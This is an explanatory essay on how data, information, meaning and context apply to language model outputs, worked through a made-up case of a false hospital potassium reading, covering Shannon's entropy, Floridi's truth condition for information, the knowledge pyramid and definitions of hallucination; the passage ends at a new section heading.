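# Data, information, meaning and context in the outputs of language models

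## What are data, information, meaning and context?

Data, information, meaning and context are terms from philosophy, engineering and information science that describe how a person learns about the world from marks on a page or characters on a screen. Data are distinguishable marks or signals, such as letters, digits or pulses in a wire, considered apart from any meaning. Meaning is what a well-formed string of marks conveys under the conventions of a language. Context is the situation in which someone produces or reads the string, including who is speaking, to whom, when and for what purpose. Information is the hardest of the four to define. Engineers use the word for a quantity that doesn't depend on meaning, many philosophers use it for meaningful content about something, and writers on management use it for one level in a hierarchy that leads to wisdom.

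The distinctions matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these programs output only strings of symbols. Whether a string means something, whether it is true, whether any evidence supports it, and whether it informs the reader are separate questions. People who confuse them tend to assume that a fluent sentence is also meaningful, true, supported by evidence or informative.

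### A potassium reading

In a made-up case, a doctor on a hospital ward queries the laboratory's database for a patient's latest blood potassium level, and the database returns "6.1".

The three characters "6.1" are the data. Their meaning comes from the laboratory's conventions, which include the column they are in, that column's unit and the patient number at the start of the row. Under those conventions, the string means that this patient had 6.1 millimoles of potassium per litre (mmol/L) when a nurse drew the sample. Healthy adults have roughly 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L, and a level above 6 can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor who reads the string correctly has reason to worry.

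The reading is wrong, though. Red blood cells hold many times more potassium than the fluid around them, and some of the cells in this sample burst while the nurse was drawing it, which laboratories call haemolysis. Potassium leaked into the fluid that the analyser measured and pushed the value up. The patient's real level was a normal 4.4. The database holds exactly the characters that the analyser sent, so the reading has data integrity, which means that nothing has altered, lost or corrupted the data between source and use. The reading is also intelligible, even though it is false about the patient.

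The doctor needs some context to know what "6.1" means and other context to notice that it may be wrong. Under the heading "glucose", "6.1" would describe a blood sugar level, and on a seismologist's screen it would describe an earthquake. The condition of the sample doesn't change what "6.1" means, but it gives the doctor a reason to disbelieve it. Yesterday's result, a normal heart tracing, healthy kidneys, or a nurse's remark that the vein was hard to find would do the same. None of this has to appear in the co-text, the words and numbers around the reading on the screen. The doctor's purpose is also part of the context, since a value good enough for the ward's monthly averages may not be nearly reliable enough to justify emergency treatment.

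Now suppose the hospital puts a language model between the doctor and the database, and the screen shows the sentence "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" instead of a number. The model composed this sentence, so it is a generated statement rather than a retrieved record. It omits the record's figure, unit and sample time, and adds a clinical judgement with the word "dangerously". The present tense also shifts the claim from the time of the blood draw to the time of reading. Here the sentence is false because the underlying record is false, but a generated sentence can also be false when every record is correct, because of how a model produces text.

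### How a model composes a sentence

The UK government's guidance on generative AI, *AI Insights* (updated in December 2025), describes the early steps. A tokeniser first splits the input into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. "Potassium" might become two tokens, and "6.1" might become three. The program then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that partly represents how the token relates to others, and adds a code for the token's position to preserve word order. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes some of the numbers from other tokens' lists into each token's list, and another network transforms the result.

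At the end of the stack the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the text so far runs "The patient's potassium is dangerously". With invented round numbers, and only four candidates where a real model has many thousands, the probabilities for the next token might be:

| Next token | Probability |
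|---|---|
| high | 1/2 |
| low | 1/4 |
| raised | 1/8 |
| elevated | 1/8 |

The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these figures, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text, runs the calculation again on the longer text, and draws another token. It repeats this process until it draws a marker that ends the output.

Operators can adjust the draw through a setting called temperature. The program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This raises "high" from 50 per cent to about 73 and cuts "low" from 25 per cent to about 18. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the program always takes the most probable token.

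If a doctor put the same request to the model a hundred times at the original setting, about twenty-five of the answers would include "dangerously low", whereas the database would return "6.1" every time. The two also differ when there is nothing to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives the example of a query that returns "no documents found", and notes that this reply is itself information, though negative. A language model has no built-in equivalent. It computes probabilities for the next token whatever text it receives, so it can complete "The patient's potassium is" even for a patient whose blood nobody has tested. It may well produce "not available" if its training has made those words probable there, but it would sample them the same way it samples a number.

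Hospitals and other users can make the right tokens much more probable by placing the record in the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model still predicts each token instead of looking it up. Once it has written "6" and a decimal point, any of the ten digits can complete a potassium reading, so "6.7" is as well formed as "6.1". *AI Insights* concludes that a model's responses aren't guaranteed to be correct, because the model predicts likely outputs, which can be wrong.

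### Shannon's measure and Weaver's three problems

People composed text by weighted random draws before computers could. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a series of approximations to English by hand. He began with letters chosen entirely at random, then used letters with the frequencies they have in English, and then made each letter depend on the one or two before it. To choose the dependent letters, he opened a book at random and noted a letter, turned to another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed it. Finally, he did the same with whole words. The result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he judged not at all unreasonable as English. He stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

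A language model takes this procedure much further. It conditions on thousands of preceding tokens, while Shannon's last sample conditioned on one word, and it calculates its probabilities, while he looked his up. His last sample mentions an attack on an English writer, but it doesn't describe a real attack. The text grew more like English at every step, yet the only facts about the world that entered it were the habits of people who write English. Whether the same is true of a system trained on a large share of everything people have written is a much harder question, and Shannon's sample can't settle it.

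Shannon wanted to know how much telegraph or telephone capacity a message needs, and he wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer who designs a telegraph line doesn't know which message a customer will send, so the line has to be able to carry any possible message. The capacity needed depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is.

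He therefore looked for a quantity H that would measure how much choice a source has, or equally how uncertain a receiver is before the message arrives, and he laid down three requirements. H should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all the outcomes are equally likely, H should grow with their number. And if someone breaks one choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice weighted by how often it occurs. Shannon proved that only one kind of formula meets all three, apart from a constant that fixes the unit:

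H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, Σ means "add up over all the outcomes", and log₂ of a number is the power to which one raises 2 to get that number. H is measured in bits. Shannon called H the entropy of the set of probabilities because its formula has the same form as the one for entropy in statistical physics.

Suppose the laboratory's analyser can report only eight potassium values, including 6.1 and 4.4, all equally likely as far as the doctor knows. Each has probability 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3. The sum has eight terms of 1/8 × 3, so H is 3 bits. This means that three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, are enough to identify the value. The false reading carries 3 bits, and the true one would have carried 3 bits as well, because the formula depends only on the probabilities of the values and not on the patient's actual potassium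 level.

"Carries" is a convenient shorthand here, but the mathematician Warren Weaver warned against taking it literally. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), which explained Shannon's theory to a wider audience, he insisted that information in this sense belongs to the whole situation of choice, while meaning belongs to the individual message. He wrote that information relates more to what you could say than to what you do say. In his example, a sender can transmit either the text of the King James Bible or the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the situation has one bit of information, and a single electrical relay can signal the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, does assign a value to single outcomes, −log₂ pᵢ, and treats H as the average of those values. On that reading, one can speak of a 3-bit message without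 much harm.

The four invented next-token probabilities are a better test because they are unequal. For 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375, or 1.75 bits. One can check Shannon's third requirement on the same figures by splitting the choice in two. The first choice, between "high" and anything else, is even and worth 1 bit. Half of the time, a second choice follows among the other three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is worth 1.5 bits. One plus half of 1.5 is again 1.75. Less probable tokens score more bits, and mistakes are often improbable. Here "high" scores 1 bit and "low" scores 2, so if the record in the model's input reads 6.1 and the model writes "dangerously low", the sentence that contradicts the record scores twice as much as the sentence that agrees with it.

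The opposite extreme is a source that can produce only one message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the raven in Edgar Allan Poe's poem, which answers "nevermore" to everything and so produces zero bits. A model at temperature zero is similar in that its output is fixed for a given input, so someone who knew both the model and the input completely would have no uncertainty about the output. The doctor lacks that knowledge and might learn a good deal from the same output. The number of bits depends on whose probabilities are used, and the model's probabilities describe which token it will produce next rather than how much a reader might learn.

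Weaver distinguished three problems of communication. The technical problem, which the theory addresses, is how accurately a system can transmit symbols. The semantic problem is how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the sender's intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the received meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wants. In the potassium example, the screen shows the characters that the analyser sent, and the doctor correctly understands that the laboratory meant 6.1 mmol/L for this patient, so the technical and semantic problems are solved. If the doctor then starts the treatment that laboratories want for dangerously high potassium, the effectiveness problem is solved too, even though the patient is being treated for an excess of potassium that doesn't exist.

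Weaver's list has no separate question about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his semantic problems as "relating to meaning and truth", but his own wording only compares what the receiver understood with what the sender meant, and these can match even when the message is false. His wording also requires a sender who meant something. A laboratory has conventions and staff who can be asked about them, but it is an open question who or what fills the sender's role for a generated sentence.

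Weaver thought that the technical theory reached a long way into the other two levels, partly because signals that never arrive cannot convey a meaning, so he would have disagreed that the theory is shallow. He was right about the signals, which is why engineers check transmission first. But the dependence runs only one way, since perfect transmission does not make a message true, even though bad transmission can ruin its meaning.

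### Data plus meaning

Outside engineering, the most common account of information starts from the other end and builds meaning in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what it calls the General Definition of Information, and the definition has three conditions. A piece of information consists of one or more data. The data are well formed, in the sense that someone or something has put them together by the rules of a code or language. And the well-formed data are meaningful under that code or language. Floridi (2003), in *From Data to Semantic Information*, calls it the standard definition and documents how widely information science and database design had adopted it. One textbook he quotes puts it in a single line: "Information equals data plus meaning". (Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Bari and Oxford, also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so the two sources are not independent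 of each other.)

"6..1" consists of data but breaks the rules for writing decimals. "Potassium 6.1 furlongs" follows the grammar of laboratory reports but is meaningless, because a furlong is a unit of length. "6.1" in the potassium column meets all three conditions, and so does "The patient's potassium is dangerously high". Current language models seldom write anything ill formed or meaningless, so almost everything they produce counts as information under this definition, whether it is true or false. Floridi thinks this shows a fault in the definition and wants to require that information also be true, but other philosophers reject this requirement.

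Floridi defines a datum as a lack of uniformity, a difference between two things, which he writes as d = (x ≠ y). His example is a black dot on a white sheet of paper. The datum is the difference between the dot and the paper, so the paper is as much a part of it as the dot. If the sheet were black all over, there would be no dot to see.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such differences at three levels, and the potassium reading involves all three. The first is a difference in potassium concentration between blood samples, the second is a difference between electrical states in the analyser, and the third is a difference between symbols on the screen, such as a "6" instead of a "4". The burst cells changed the concentration at the first level, before the analyser measured it, so inspecting the symbols cannot reveal the problem. Tokens belong to the third level. When a model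 outputs a token, the token is an index number that differs from every other index number in the vocabulary, and that difference is enough to make it a datum.

Data can also be divided into primary data, metadata and operational data. Primary data are what a system exists to convey, here the potassium reading. Metadata describe other data, and include the unit, the time of collection and the patient's number. Operational data concern the working of the system, and they bear directly on the doctor's problem. In the encyclopedia's example, a car has a red light that flashes when the battery is low and a yellow light that flashes when the car's checking system is faulty. A driver who sees both has reason to doubt the red light. Many laboratory analysers similarly produce an index of how much haemolysis a sample shows, which serves as the yellow light in the potassium case. Anyone who reports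 "6.1" without that index conveys the primary datum intact but omits the one item that would have given the doctor reason not to trust it. A model that condenses a laboratory report into a sentence can make the same omission, and the shorter the summary, the more likely it is to leave out the warning first.

Floridi's definition also allows data to have a meaning that nobody understands. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs before scholars found the Rosetta Stone, but Floridi argues that they already had their meaning and that the discovery only gave people access to it. Some of the textbook definitions he quotes are stricter, and one requires data to be "meaningful to the recipient". Under that definition, a generated summary written in clinical shorthand is information for the doctor but perhaps not for the patient reading the same file. Under Floridi's, it is information for both, even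 if the patient can't understand it.

Neither version explains how data acquire meaning. Floridi calls this "one of the hardest problems in semantics", and the definition requires only that the data already have a meaning. This gap does not matter for a laboratory reading, because people set up the column and can state its rules. For text from a language model, however, it leaves open the most disputed question, which is where any meaning comes from.

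### From data to wisdom

Information science has a third way of relating the terms, probably the one most people outside philosophy have met. It arranges data, information, knowledge and wisdom as a pyramid, with plentiful data at the base and scarce wisdom at the top. Frické (2019), in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, describes the model as widely used throughout information science and knowledge management. Its best-known source is Russell Ackoff's 1989 article "From Data to Wisdom". According to Eduardo (2026), in a paper also titled *From Data to Wisdom*, Ackoff described the hierarchy in prose and never drew a pyramid. He also included a fifth level, understanding, between knowledge and wisdom, which most later versions leave out.

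The hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom is closer to a picture than to a theory, because there is little agreement on how each level becomes the next. It is appealing because each level seems to consist of the one below plus something extra. Someone collects readings (data), learns what they refer to (information), sees patterns in them (knowledge) and finally judges well what to do (wisdom). *The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) compared how several widely read textbooks describe each level. According to Eduardo's summary, the books usually define each level in terms of the one below it, agree much less about the process that turns one into the next, and cover wisdom only briefly. Eduardo also cites a study by Chaim Zins that collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 scholars.

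Martin Frické raised a more fundamental objection in *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), an earlier article with nearly the same title as his review. He argued that the hierarchy is unsound and encourages bad method, and he traced it to two doctrines in the philosophy of science. Inductivism is the view that knowledge is built up from uninterpreted observations, and operationalism is the view that a concept is the same thing as the procedure for measuring it.

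The potassium reading is a problem for both views. The number 6.1 exists because people already had a theory of electrolytes, a reason to think that potassium matters to the heart, and an instrument built on both. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic whom Eduardo cites, reversed the pyramid on similar grounds, arguing that people need knowledge before they can have information, and information before they can have data. A strict operationalist would hold that the patient's potassium is whatever the procedure yields, and would then struggle to explain how 6.1 could be a mistake. One could answer that the proper procedure includes an undamaged sample. But to see that damage matters, one must already know something about red cells that the procedure didn't supply and that couldn't be learned from the data.

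Eduardo accepts the criticism but tries to preserve the vocabulary. His proposal, the Data-to-Wisdom Epistemic Architecture for AI, keeps Ackoff's five terms, restoring "understanding", but treats them as functions rather than levels. These functions are kinds of work that people and systems do during an inquiry, and the work can begin with any of them and return to any other. Each function is used to answer a different question. The last column applies them to the ward.

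| Function | Eduardo's question, in short | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What did someone observe? | The analyser reported 6.1 |
| Information | What does the observation mean? | Potassium, in mmol/L, for this patient, at this hour |
| Knowledge | What do models and theories represent or predict? | A level above 6 endangers the heart |
| Understanding | How reliable are the results, and why might they fail? | Burst cells raise the reading |
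| Wisdom | Which action is justified? | Draw a second sample before treating, or treat at once? |

The doctor who suspects a damaged sample orders another blood test, moving from understanding back to data. The pyramid doesn't account for this because it only describes moving up from data. A doctor who must decide within minutes starts at the top, with the question of what to do, and uses it to choose which observations to make.

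Eduardo's best argument for keeping understanding separate comes from Bayesian statistics, the branch that treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence arrives. The revision follows Bayes' theorem:

p(θ | y, M) = p(y | θ, M) × p(θ | M) / p(y | M)

Let θ be the patient's actual potassium, y the reading of 6.1, and M the set of assumptions in use, including the assumption that the sample was sound. Then p(θ | M) is what the doctor believed before the reading, p(y | θ, M) is how probable such a reading would be for each possible actual level, and the left-hand side is what the doctor ought to believe afterwards. With a precise analyser, and no strong earlier evidence against a high level, the answer will lie close to 6.1. That conclusion is wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the assumption about the sample is false. Every term in the theorem is conditional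 on M, so the calculation can't test M itself. Someone has to do that separately, and Eduardo assigns that step to understanding and the theorem's output to knowledge.

He applies the same separation to generative AI. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system reads scanned invoices, extracts the amounts, proposes billing codes and flags suspicious claims. Older text-recognition software tends to fail visibly, with garbled characters, whereas systems built on language models can return a fluent, plausible value that is nowhere on the page. If the next component accepts that value, the mistake can pass through coding and pricing into a decision about somebody's claim without anyone noticing. One invoice shows 1,200 dollars for a procedure that normally has an allowed amount of 400, which might point to fraud, several units of treatment, a different procedure or a misread digit. Eduardo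 advises treating each intermediate output as a fresh observation, open to challenge and labelled with its origin. He also warns against relying on the system that produced an answer to assess it. On the ward, this means that the doctor treats "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" as data, something a model wrote at a certain time from certain inputs, rather than as knowledge about the patient.

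That advice is useful, but one could give it without the five terms. The proposal is a single-author conceptual paper with no experiment, and Eduardo states that the architecture introduces no new methods and only gives existing ones a common vocabulary. It also retains some of the problems Rowley found. Information is still "data interpreted within a context", which defines it in terms of what used to be the level below it. Knowledge is also a loose category, since it includes models and claims that later evidence may overturn. Eduardo adds that a model or prediction in this category is not automatically warranted knowledge, but readers who take the word in its everyday sense will assume that it is. Replacing levels with functions fixes the direction of the hierarchy, which was Frické's main target, but leaves the definitions about as vague as they were.

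### Reliability and assurance

Reliability and assurance concern the systems that produce statements. Reliability is how often a system does what its users require under stated conditions of use. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties people claim for it.

Reliability is defined by a requirement and a set of conditions, and changing either can change a model's success rate, so the rate is of little use to a buyer unless both are stated. For example, a model might turn 1,000 potassium records into sentences and restate every record faithfully, although 30 of the records have false values because they came from damaged samples. If the requirement is fidelity to the record, the model succeeds every time. If the requirement is a true sentence about the patient, it succeeds 970 times, and handling the records better would not raise that figure. If the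 same model is used on a ward where veins are hard to find and 100 in every 1,000 samples are damaged, its success rate on the second requirement falls to 90 per cent, although the model has not changed.

Assurance depends on what people have evidence for, so it doesn't always match reliability. A model may be highly reliable on a ward where no one has ever checked it, in which case the staff who rely on it are lucky but have no assurance. Or a doctor may feel confident after using it for a month without mishap, but with little justification, because patients with false readings went home before anyone drew a second sample. Engineers who need more than this set out an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

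The evidence has to come from comparing the outputs with something else. *AI Insights* advises public bodies to log a model's inputs and outputs, and to validate the outputs against ground truth or expert judgement. On the ward, ground truth would be a second, undamaged sample. Such evidence also goes out of date. The guidance warns developers who test on a small model and then deploy a larger one that they must repeat the full set of tests and add more for the larger model's new capabilities.

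## Is a false output information?

The standard definition of information requires only well-formed data with a meaning, so "The patient's potassium is dangerously high" counts as information even when the patient's potassium is normal. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, rejects that result and cites the philosopher Paul Grice's remark that false information "is not an inferior kind of information; it just is not information". Others think a false report is information that is wrong, much as a false sentence is still a sentence. The dispute predates language models by decades, and much of it grew out of an attempt to measure the content of sentences.

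### Counting what a sentence rules out

In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap wanted to do for meaning what Shannon had done for signals. Their idea was that a sentence has more content the more possibilities it excludes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the content of a sentence s is the set of possible worlds in which s is false:

Cont(s) = {x ∈ W : x ⊢ ¬s}

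A possible world is a complete way things could be, and W is the set of all possible worlds. The right-hand side is the set of worlds x in which "not s" holds. The probabilities of those worlds add up to one minus the probability that s is true.

Let A be "the patient's potassium is high" and B be "the patient is allergic to penicillin". If the two statements are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, there are four equally likely possibilities.

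| Sentence | Possibilities excluded | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A or not A | none | 0 |
| A or B | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| A | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| A and not A | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Most of this ordering is sensible, since anyone who asserts "A and B" takes a bigger risk of being wrong than someone who asserts only "A". The problem is in the bottom row, where a contradiction gets the highest score because it excludes every possibility, including the actual one. Cevolani reports that Carnap and Bar-Hillel themselves called this "counterintuitive", and Floridi later named it the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox.

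Truth doesn't affect the score in the other rows either. If the patient has normal potassium and no allergy, both parts of "A and B" are false, yet it scores 3/4, while the true sentence "not A" scores 1/2. One can defend this by treating the score as a measure of how much a speaker claims, whether or not the claim is right.

### From the paradox to a truth condition

Floridi thought the concept behind the measure was too broad, so he narrowed it in steps. He began with a rule that assigns zero content only to tautologies, which are sentences such as "A or not A" that are true in every possible world. Even contradictions have some content under this rule. A collection of sentences therefore loses content only through physical damage, and anyone can increase the total by adding more contradictions.

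Floridi then assigned zero content to contradictions too. This removes the paradox and also lets the total fall as sentences are added, because two sentences that each have content have none together if they contradict each other. He thinks most defenders of the standard definition have this rule in mind. To show what is wrong with it, he supposes that the last copy of an ancient work records, correctly, that Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome. A copyist writes instead that Sextus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. Both sentences could have been true, so under this rule no information is lost. Floridi finds that unacceptable, and his final rule gives content only to sentences that are true but might have been false.

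The paradox doesn't establish his full conclusion, because one can assign zero information to contradictions and let ordinary falsehoods keep their scores. His conclusion also requires the miscopied sentence to have less information than the original, rather than the same amount of wrong information, and the two sides dispute this. *Does semantic information need to be truthful?*, an article in *Synthese*, likewise argues that a truth-neutral conception of information can handle the paradox if it separates being information from being informative.

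The final rule also has an awkward result, because it gives a truth and a falsehood together exactly the content of the truth alone. If a copyist wrote the negation of a correct sentence beneath it, the total content would stay the same, whereas under the earlier rule, which gives zero content only to tautologies and contradictions, it would fall to zero. A reader who couldn't tell which sentence to believe would probably prefer the earlier rule.

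### False constables and rotten food

Floridi's best-known argument, which doesn't depend on the measure, uses a distinction between two kinds of adjective that he takes from the philosopher Peter Geach. A male constable is both male and a constable, so the phrase "male constable" splits into two claims. "False constable" doesn't split this way, because a false constable is not a constable. "False proposition" does split, because "The earth has two moons" is both false and a proposition. Floridi claims that "false information" does not, since it would be a mistake to call that sentence information about the earth's moons and then add that it is false. He concludes that false information is not a kind of information.

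Floridi also answers nine reasons for counting falsehoods as information, using the example of a dinner party. Two guests are coming, one of them vegetarian, but the host is told that three are coming, one of them vegetarian. This report might count as information because it is partly true, it correctly implies that more than one guest will come, and a host who relies on it will cook enough. Floridi replies that only the true part or the true implication is information, and that the host is lucky, because the real number might have been a hundred. He concedes that a false report with known margins of error can be more useful than a true but nearly empty one, such as "fewer than a thousand guests". The same applies to a laboratory reading of 6.1 for a true level of 6.08, which is strictly false but accurate enough to use.

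The philosopher Fred Dretske also argued that information has to be true, because information is what can yield knowledge and knowledge has to be true. Floridi (2009), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth as Correctness for Semantic Information*, compares this to nested Russian dolls, with truth inside information and information inside knowledge. He acknowledges critics who find his analysis too restrictive. One of them, James Fetzer, defended the consequences that Floridi had called indefensible, including the claims that information can be false and that tautologies are information.

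Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, start from the way cognitive scientists and computer scientists use the word. They distinguish natural information, which depends on reliable correlations, from nonnatural information, which typically depends on conventions. Spots carry natural information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have it. Three rings on a bus bell carry nonnatural information that the bus is full, because drivers and passengers have agreed on the signal. For natural information, they require only that the signal raise a probability:

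P(o is G | s is F) > P(o is G | s is not F)

Here, s is the signal, F is the state it is in, o is the thing in question, G is the state o might be in, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 have high potassium, and that the analyser gives a high reading for all 50 and for another 30 whose potassium is normal but whose blood cells burst. Of the 80 patients with high readings, 62.5 per cent have high potassium, compared with none of the other 920. A high reading therefore carries natural information about high potassium for all 80 patients, including those 30. Scarantino and Piccinini grant that a signal carries the information *that* potassium is high only when it is high, but claim that it can carry information *about* high potassium even when the level is normal.

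Their test can distinguish two language models that write the same words. If one model writes "high" for those 80 patients and nobody else, its sentence carries as much natural information as the reading. If another writes "high" for 80 patients regardless of their records, about 5 per cent of them will have high potassium, the same share as among the other patients. Its sentence then carries no natural information about potassium, although it has the same conventional meaning as the first model's.

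Scarantino and Piccinini appeal to ordinary usage to argue that nonnatural information can be false. If a distracted driver rings three times on an almost empty bus, people would say that the rings gave false information. They also argue, in a passage quoted in the blog post *False Information* on The Informational Turn, that Floridi's splitting test begs the question, because only someone who already believes that falsehoods aren't information will refuse to split "false information". The post adds that the comparison with a constable is weak, since information can be true or false and a constable can't. Its author still accepts a truth condition, but wants a better reason for it. The Informational Turn also quotes the logician Michael Dunn, who argues that people expect true answers at a railway information booth because of their purpose in asking, not because of what "information" means.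 He points out that people likewise expect something edible at a food stall, but "rotten food is still food".

In his reply in *The Philosophy of Information*, Floridi (2010) conceded that the word "information" has many legitimate uses and that cognitive scientists needn't stop talking about information processing. Botanists class tomatoes as fruit, but supermarkets can shelve them with the salad without confusing shoppers. Anyone who dislikes the truth condition can take his account as one of "premium semantic information". But he maintained that a customer who is given the wrong opening hours and finds the shop shut can complain of having received no information at all.

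After that concession, much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "information". Dunn could say that the customer received information that was bad, and he and Floridi would still agree on everything that happened to the customer. Each side can restate the other's claims by adding or removing the word "true".

Which concept of information a job needs is a substantive question. Engineers have to store, send and summarise reports before anyone knows which ones are true, so they need a concept that applies to reports whose truth is unknown. Someone explaining how people come to know things needs a concept that requires truth. The *Synthese* article treats semantic information as neutral about truth, and true information as a subconcept needed to explain how people become informed. That division seems right to me. Whether a high reading makes high potassium more probable is also a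 substantive question, which anyone can answer by counting patients.

### Support as a separate requirement

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply the truth condition to language models. In their scheme, data are sequences of tokens, content is well-formed and meaningful data, and information is true content. Knowledge is information that someone can explain, justify or otherwise support.

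They define hallucination by comparing two routes from a person's question to an answer. On the human route, an idealised person consults the relevant documents and interprets them, which yields a set of propositions, P_human(h). The letter h stands for the person's situation, including background knowledge, goals and the question itself. On the other route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which yields the set P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound, or free of hallucination, when

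P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every proposition in the model's set is also in the human set. In their example, someone asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains a hallucination. A refusal to answer yields the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so it is always sound. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate, and a low hallucination rate therefore says little on its own about whether a model is any use.

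A hallucination in this sense is an unsupported output, which Floridi and colleagues note may be true by accident. They later depart from this sense and describe hallucinations as "untrue or meaningless".

An output free of hallucination can also be false, because the benchmark comes from documents, which can be wrong. Floridi and colleagues allow for untruths in the documents and for contradictory readings of them in P_human(h). They separately define a proposition P as the set of possible worlds in which it holds, and P is true if that set contains the actual world, w* (w* ∈ P). The soundness condition doesn't involve w*, so a sound answer can include a falsehood, but only one already in the human set. In the ward example, a doctor who read the record would also have concluded that the potassium was 6.1.

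Support also depends on the situation of the person asking. Two doctors with different patients might type "What's the latest potassium?", and the model might receive nothing else. To be safe for both, it can assert only what both patients' records support. Floridi and colleagues express this as the intersection of P_human(h) over every situation that could have produced the prompt. If one record shows 6.1 and the other 4.4, the intersection contains no figure, and the model should decline to give one.

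### Four cases

Truth and support can combine in four ways. In the table, a sentence is supported if it agrees with the patient's record.

| Case | Record | Actual level | Model's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 4.4 | 4.4 | "Potassium was 4.4" |
| True and unsupported | 6.1 | 4.4 | "Potassium was 4.4" |
| False and supported | 6.1 | 4.4 | "Potassium was 6.1" |
| False and unsupported | 4.4 | 4.4 | "Potassium was 6.7" |

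The true and supported sentence counts as information under every definition, and it is the only one of the four that could give the doctor knowledge.

A sentence can also be true but unsupported, as when the model miscopies a faulty reading and happens to state the patient's real level. Floridi and colleagues count this as a hallucination and, because it is true, also as information. Floridi had already accepted a similar result in an example he borrows from Bertrand Russell, in which someone reads the time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If the watch shows three o'clock, that person has the information that it is three o'clock but does not know that it is.

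Floridi and colleagues give a real case of true but unsupported output. A user asked the customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, how to write some Python code, and it gave a correct answer that had no basis in the company's support documents. They class this as the same structural failure as an invented fact. I find that hard to accept without qualification, because programming manuals would have supported the answer. Whether an output is unsupported depends on the body of evidence it is checked against, and whoever runs the evaluation has to choose that evidence.

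The sentence from the ward is false but supported by the record, so anyone who checks it against the record will accept it. A doctor may then treat a healthy patient, whether we call the sentence misinformation, as Floridi would, or false information, as Dunn would.

Floridi and colleagues' example of false and unsupported output is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer a rule about refunds for bereavement fares that was not in the airline's policy. They count this as a failure whether the invented rule replaces the real one or appears beside it. An airline's documents largely determine its policy, so an output that contradicts them is both unsupported and false. A laboratory record, by contrast, only reports a fact about someone's blood, and can be wrong.

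### Are models indifferent to truth?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to the word "hallucination". They think it suggests an occasional misperception by a system that usually perceives the world correctly, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech made without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They call the output soft bullshit if there is only this indifference, and hard bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

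If indifference means not caring, the claim is true of every program, including the database that returned "6.1", so it doesn't distinguish language models. A more useful question is whether the output would have changed if the facts had. Suppose a model has the record in its input and restates it faithfully. Its sentence would change if someone changed the record from 6.1 to 4.4, but not if the patient's level changed and the record stayed the same. The output depends on the patient's blood only through the record, much like the answer of a clerk who has only the file. If the record is missing and the model produces a figure anyway, the figure depends on neither the record nor the blood, and the model can fairly be called indifferent.

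In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Sarah Fisher (2024) argued that models can bullshit because they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true. She added that suitable guardrails can prevent this, so a model's propensity to bullshit depends on how it is made.

Floridi and colleagues hold that models cannot literally lie, because they make no commitments and bear no responsibility for their output. They place that responsibility on the people who design, operate and use the models. If they are right, hard bullshit also requires a person with something to hide, such as a vendor who sells unchecked output as checked. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are still right that the same process produces both true and false sentences, so a confident tone is no evidence of truth. But their label applies equally to all four rows of the table, so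 it doesn't help a doctor decide which sentences to doubt.

Suppose the model that restated 1,000 records now miscopies 20 of them, and one of those 20 sentences happens to match the patient's real level. The other 980 sentences match the records, but 30 of them are false because the samples were damaged. Checking against fresh, undamaged samples would show that 951 sentences are true, including the one that is true by luck, which the hospital can't count on again. The staff can't work out either the 980 or the 951 from the other, so they have to check truth and support separately, whether or not they call a false sentence information.

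## Where does the meaning of an output come from?

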